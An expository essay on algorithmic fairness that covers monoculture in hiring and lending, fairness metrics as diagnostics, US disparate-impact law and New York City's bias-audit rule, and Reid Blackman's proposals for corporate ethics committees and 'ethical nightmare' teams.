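Some harms appear only when many organisations use the same system. Suppose ten employers each screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people in every group. If the ten systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same system, and it scores her the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. In both cases, an audit of any one employer would find the same 10% error rate for every group.

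The philosopher Kathleen Creel studies this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture. In the abstract of a talk at MIT's LIDS research laboratory, she warns that a person who keeps being assessed by the same model may be "wrongly rejected again and again". According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), she and Hellman consider such exclusion unfair even if overall accuracy is high. If the people shut out are scattered across every race and sex, comparing groups would not reveal them, even in an audit of the whole industry.

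Creel, a guest on Blackman's podcast episode *Tyranny of the One Best Algorithm* (2024), proposed adding randomness to the systems. In his description of the episode, Blackman leaves open whether that is a good idea.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people. When one firm hires its top candidate, the next can hire the runner-up, even if both use the same ranking. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. In the example of the ten employers above, a shared algorithm seems to exclude more people only because each employer applies a fixed cutoff, so using different algorithms increases the number of jobs. This is a good reply about hiring, but it is weaker for lending, where a bank may be able to approve everyone who clears its cutoff.

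Hedden and Raghavan take another worry more seriously. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan 2021) presents a model in which two firms can each do better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, yet together hire worse candidates than if both had kept their own. This can happen because independent systems bring more information to the market. Combining many algorithms into one might solve the problem, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that it is practical.

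Neither dispute is one that a company can resolve by testing its own software, because the answer depends on what other companies use.

### Tests without certificates

Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote one of the impossibility proofs, takes a position between the two views. Following Rediet Abebe and colleagues, he suggests using metrics as diagnostic tests, which can reveal bad behaviour but can't show that an algorithm is fair.

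The hypothetical lender described earlier could use its unequal false positive rates this way, as a reason to find out why reliable people in the first group look risky. If their credit files omit rent payments, the lender can collect better data. If they have lower incomes and smaller savings, better data may change little, and the lender faces a harder question about whom it should lend to.

IBM, Microsoft and Google all publish toolkits for such tests, but Raghavan explains why requiring every algorithm to pass a standard set can't work. The metrics conflict, so every algorithm in practice fails at least one test, and a failure means little until someone decides whether it matters in that use. His proposal therefore still needs the judgment that Blackman wants from experts, though they would be interpreting results rather than choosing a metric to satisfy.

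The rival views have more in common than the dispute suggests. Long and Hedden allow that failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors regard metrics as "at best diagnostics" and oppose treating them as constraints that a system must satisfy.

### Where the views part

Long and Narayanan disagree about whether any metric has moral weight in every context. Long thinks calibration does, once the thresholds are right, and Hedden is inclined to agree. Narayanan doesn't treat any metric that way. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract, and that they discover what they prefer only by choosing between actual policies. If that is true of fairness, Blackman is right to want decisions about particular uses, but experts may not be able to pick a metric until they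 have seen what each option would do. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) look for a middle position in which predictions can be unjust in themselves, but the standards for judging them may vary with the situation.

The other disagreement is about how much choosing a good metric achieves. Hedden would often leave a fair predictor alone and correct injustice elsewhere, while Narayanan and Green would start with the institution. Blackman could accept most of Narayanan's examples, since his experts may reject every metric. He could add, though this too is a reconstruction, that a bank about to launch a model must decide which disparities to tolerate long before voters agree about redistribution.

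Narayanan's sharpest criticism is of companies, which he says turned demands for justice into "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" that they could satisfy with technical tweaks and self-regulation. Blackman's experts would work inside such companies. If their only job were to choose a metric, they could pick the best one available for video interviews and the software would still score a candidate higher for having a bookshelf in view.

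## Who should choose, and how companies organise the choice

Blackman does not want either data scientists or an ethicist to choose a fairness metric alone. He told SAP that a company's AI ethics programme needs people from risk management, compliance, cybersecurity and the general counsel's office, as well as, "in my strong opinion", an ethicist. The chief executive and the board should champion the programme. The chief data officer or chief analytics officer should own it, because they oversee the people who build the models.

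### What each expert adds

The ethicist has the least obvious job. In the Pondering AI interview, Blackman said the ethicist offers ways of thinking about a hard case and helps colleagues work through positions they don't share, rather than acting as a "moral priest" who pronounces on right and wrong. He admitted that recommending ethicists sounds self-serving.

At the hypothetical lender, an ethicist could separate the complaint that the bank wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from the complaint that it knows too little about them. The lawyer knows which remedies the bank may legally use. The business lead knows whether a flag leads to a refusal or to a call from a debt counsellor, and what each mistake costs. The data scientist still has to tell them how a new threshold would change each group's error rates.

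Such a group can't examine every model, so Blackman wants developers to learn to "smell the ethical smoke" and know whom to alert. One company he knows has an office that teams can ask for help, and another has a single "ethical champion" who passes questions to a committee. He hopes no company leaves the hard cases to one person.

How much a committee achieves depends on whether it can stop a project. Blackman's preferred model is the institutional review board, which hospitals and universities use to vet research on human subjects. IEEE's *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks* (2021) lists among its resources his *Harvard Business Review* article arguing that any company using AI needs one. A research board can approve a study, reject it or demand changes, and the researchers can't begin without its approval. A committee with those powers could keep a bank from launching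 a model until it was satisfied with the choice of metric, whereas a product manager could ignore a committee that could only advise.

### Whether diverse teams reduce bias

Many companies respond to bias by hiring a wider range of developers or by consulting the people a system will affect. In *Ethical Machines*, Blackman calls both worthwhile but not necessarily the most effective remedies. He cites a Columbia University study, most likely *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), a field experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill and colleagues.

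The researchers had about 400 AI engineers write algorithms to predict how well people would do at mathematics. They randomly gave some engineers better training data, and others stronger incentives, a reminder about bias or technical advice. The team then checked 8.2 million predictions against the actual performance of about 20,000 people. Biased training data caused most of the bias. Women, minority engineers and engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test did not write less biased code.

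So a company should not expect a new programmer's background to fix its model. But the study also found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them. If two engineers' errors have the same variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is (1 + r)/2 times that of either engineer alone. Averaging therefore removes 10% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8 and 30% when it is 0.4. This is a reason to build diverse teams, provided the company combines their members' work.

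Cowgill's team also decided in advance what the engineers had to predict. In the health care case, the damage came from choosing cost as the target, and someone who knew how hard it was for black patients to get care might have objected. The team did not test whether diverse teams choose better targets or metrics, or whether consultation helps, so the study supports Blackman on who writes the code but gives little evidence about who should set the goal.

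### What the law leaves open

American law limits both the disparities a company may tolerate and the ways it may correct them. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately burdens a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in employment law in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. An employer whose test screens out more women than men must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that discriminates less.

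The 1991 statute also forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. This seriously hinders equalising false positive rates, which, as Long pointed out, can require a different threshold for each group. An employer that set such thresholds for a hiring test would be engaging in disparate treatment, even if the aim was to correct a disparity.

Even discarding a test can be risky. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to its firefighters, and no black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. The majority held that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence to believe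 it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

The lawyer on Blackman's committee may therefore have to reject a method of meeting a metric but still allow the metric as a test. An employer can usually change a system before using it, by dropping a question unrelated to the job or collecting better evidence about applicants, and then apply the same cutoff to everyone.

Federal agencies have pulled back from enforcing disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to make enforcing it a low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules applying the doctrine to recipients of federal money. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley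 pursue a claim against the software company Workday on behalf of other job applicants aged 40 and over. He alleges that its screening tools put those applicants at a disadvantage.

New York City has gone further than general discrimination law by prescribing a metric. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For tools that select candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. This ratio measures demographic parity. The law sets no minimum for it, so employers decide for themselves whether 0.75 is acceptable.

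Few employers appear to publish audit reports. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found reports from 18. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so outsiders can't tell which of the other 373 broke it. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

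### Judges in their own case

The experts Blackman wants to put in charge work for the company whose system they judge. In the earlier lending example, approving an applicant with a 25% risk of default costs the bank $1,750 on average, because it has a 75% chance of earning $1,000 and a 25% chance of losing $10,000. The applicant gains $3,000 on average, which is 75% of the $4,000 that a wrongful refusal would cost, leaving aside any harm from defaulting. A committee that counts both sums will tell the bank to make such loans at an average loss, and the applicants who would benefit have no vote.

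The consultant Emily Gorcenski makes a broader version of this complaint in *Book Report*, a January 2023 review of *Ethical Machines*. She finds the book practical and prefers its guidance to the empty ethics statements that many companies publish. But she thinks an ethical code must sometimes "close the valves on the flow of capital", and that Blackman, who like her has high-paying clients, avoids the subject. She calls his approach "neoliberal" because it treats ethical problems one at a time, with at best high-level guidance from executives. She does not accuse him of ethics-washing (using ethics talk as cover).

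The closest Blackman came to answering Gorcenski was later that year, when he told Pondering AI that self-regulation alone won't protect society from the worst of AI, because companies racing to release a product first will skip their checks. He wants laws with heavy penalties, and he expects most companies to ignore AI ethics until such laws exist. So he agrees with her that something outside the company must be able to stop it.

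But he wants those laws to prevent only the gravest harms, and to leave room for reasonable disagreement between companies as different as Hobby Lobby, a craft chain with conservative Christian owners, and Patagonia, a clothing company known for environmental activism. Such laws would often let companies choose between two defensible fairness metrics, so a bank could pick the cheaper one without breaking any law or holding an unreasonable view.

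As a partial safeguard, US federal rules require the research boards that Blackman takes as a model to each include at least one member with no other tie to the institution. A bank could likewise give a seat to a tenants' group or a credit counsellor, who would not represent every applicant but would have no reason to protect the bank's margin.

### Fairness as continuous management

Jing Tian, who teaches information systems at Penn State, brings more parties into the decision. In a 2026 study in *Management Information Systems Quarterly*, she and her colleagues treat fairness as a set of tensions that never go away. In an interview titled *Q&A* (Livingston, 2026), Tian gives the example of an AI system that prioritises emergency patients. A doctor might want the same criteria for everyone, a patient advocate might want to put underserved communities first, and an administrator might want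 to treat as many people as possible. Tian considers all three goals legitimate.

The study's framework, FAIR (Fairness Adaptation through AI-augmented Responsiveness), divides a system into three layers: its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. AI agents monitor each layer for new disparities, then propose and test changes. People decide which disparities matter, weigh the trade-offs and approve the changes. A central team sets minimum standards for monitoring, documentation and human approval, and the team behind each system adapts them. A tool that recommends products can make routine adjustments with little review, but one that helps decide who gets medical treatment needs much stricter oversight.

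The lending example shows why one decision at launch is not enough. If a recession doubles the second group's default rate from 20% to 40% while the system's error rates stay the same, the system will correctly flag 320 of 400 defaulters and wrongly flag 30 of 600 good borrowers. Precision in that group will rise from 80% to 91%, while in the first group it will stay at 80%. A bank that chose equal precision will no longer have it, even though the software hasn't changed.

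Blackman and Tian both want people from different fields to judge particular uses. Tian's shared standards also address part of Blackman's doubt about official guidance, since they govern how teams monitor and document fairness without dictating one metric for every system. Her plan does less about the conflict of interest, because it asks organisations to seek feedback from users and other stakeholders but still lets them decide. Continuous adjustment also creates a problem for the people being judged. A borrower whom the bank refused in March needs to know which standard it was using at the time, so she can challenge the decision.

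### Starting from nightmares

Blackman has since changed his mind about how companies should organise these decisions. His second book, *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*, came out on 21 April 2026. In a podcast interview about the book, People Managing People's *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down*, he said that his first book had defended the standard approach to responsible AI and that this approach is now "just broken". He joked that readers could burn chapters four and seven of the first book, neither of which is the chapter on bias.

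Companies usually start with values such as fairness, turn them into a company-wide policy and then require everyone to follow its procedures. Blackman has never seen a large company pass such a policy in less than nine months, and some take two years. He helped one Fortune 500 company rewrite its policy for generative AI (systems that produce text or images). AI agents arrived and made the new policy obsolete while he and his team were still putting it into practice.

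Blackman uses "agent" to mean a language model that is connected to other software and works out for itself how to reach a goal. Because every agent has different tools and permissions, a fixed list of required procedures fits them badly. He said that of 20 such procedures, perhaps ten will suit a given agent, ten will be irrelevant, and another ten that it needs will be missing. He had already objected in *Organizations Aren't Ready for the Risks of Agentic AI* (2025) that existing frameworks mainly address narrow AI, such as software that scores loan applications. The blurb on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge* compares updating those frameworks to adding tigers to a guidebook for cat owners.

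Blackman said that if someone asks a company's executives and board what fair AI looks like, "You've got a billion answers, and they're all contradictory." People agree more readily about disasters. So in his new method, a small team from several departments works out which ethical nightmares the company could face, what resources it has to avoid them and how it will train people to use those resources. The team does this for a single project or department and scores each nightmare by likelihood and severity. For a hiring tool, the team would include people from human resources and data science, probably some from legal, risk and compliance, and ideally someone from the vendor. A company can try this with two or three teams for ten weeks before deciding whether to expand it.

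This moves authority away from the technology executives he recommended as owners in the SAP interview. He now says they rose by managing technical teams and were never taught how to change a whole organisation. A head of human resources can instead start alone, without waiting for the board. The conflict of interest remains, and a vendor's representative adds another party with a commercial interest.

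One of Blackman's examples is a company discovering that its AI was systematically failing to interview women over forty. It is a good example of what his method can catch, because an audit under Local Law 144 could miss it entirely. The law requires comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two, but not by age. In this hypothetical case, the audit would report a perfect ratio between men and women:

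| Applicants | Number | Interviewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Women under 40 | 600 | 360 | 60% |
| Women 40 and over | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All women | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

A team that had named the nightmare would know to split the figures by age. It would then have to decide what counts as "systematically". It could compare interview rates among all applicants, which is demographic parity, or only among those able to do the job, which compares false negative rates if a flag means "invite". These comparisons could give different results, so the team would still have to choose a metric, though for a narrower question.

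The method may also overlook harms that nobody would call a nightmare. A gap between rates of 10% and 60% is alarming, but a gap of two percentage points, repeated across millions of loan decisions, could hurt more people without alarming anyone. Because Blackman wants companies to list reputational and legal nightmares alongside ethical ones, a team that thinks mainly of the company may also give a low severity score to a harm that never reaches a newspaper or a court.

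The new book does not appear to revisit the conflict between metrics. Blackman published the section headings for chapters two to seven on his podcast, *Ethical Machines*. They cover generative AI, agents, the failings of the standard approach and the new teams, and none mentions fairness metrics. In the interview, too, he criticises how companies organise their decisions but does not return to his earlier argument about metrics.

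### Bias in open-ended output

The classic metrics need a yes-or-no decision and an outcome to check it against, which a loan score has but a reference letter drafted by a chatbot does not. Gorcenski mentions translation software that sometimes turned the Turkish *o bir hemşire* into "she is a nurse" and *o bir bilim adamı* into "he is a scientist". The pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she", so there is no single correct answer to use in calculating a false positive rate. Someone could count how often the software uses each pronoun, but would still have to decide whether it should split them evenly, match the workforce or offer both translations.

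Testers can still measure such systems. They can ask a chatbot for reference letters about two employees with identical records but different names, repeat this many times, and compare how often the letters praise ability rather than friendliness. With these systems, someone has to choose which words to count before comparing the letters. Blackman's question about nightmares helps them choose, because a team worried about women losing promotions would look for different words from one worried about defamation.

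Agents are harder to check in advance, but they often produce a decision that the old metrics can measure. An agent that reads applications, searches the web and books interviews still either invites a candidate or does not, so an employer can compare invitation rates as before. Finding the cause of a gap in those rates is harder. Blackman compares it to investigating a helicopter crash, where the fault may lie with the designer, the manufacturer, the maintenance crew or the pilot. An agent's bias could come from the language model, a database it consulted or the employer's own changes. He therefore wants each team to build monitoring tools before launch and keep watching the system afterwards, much as Tian recommends.
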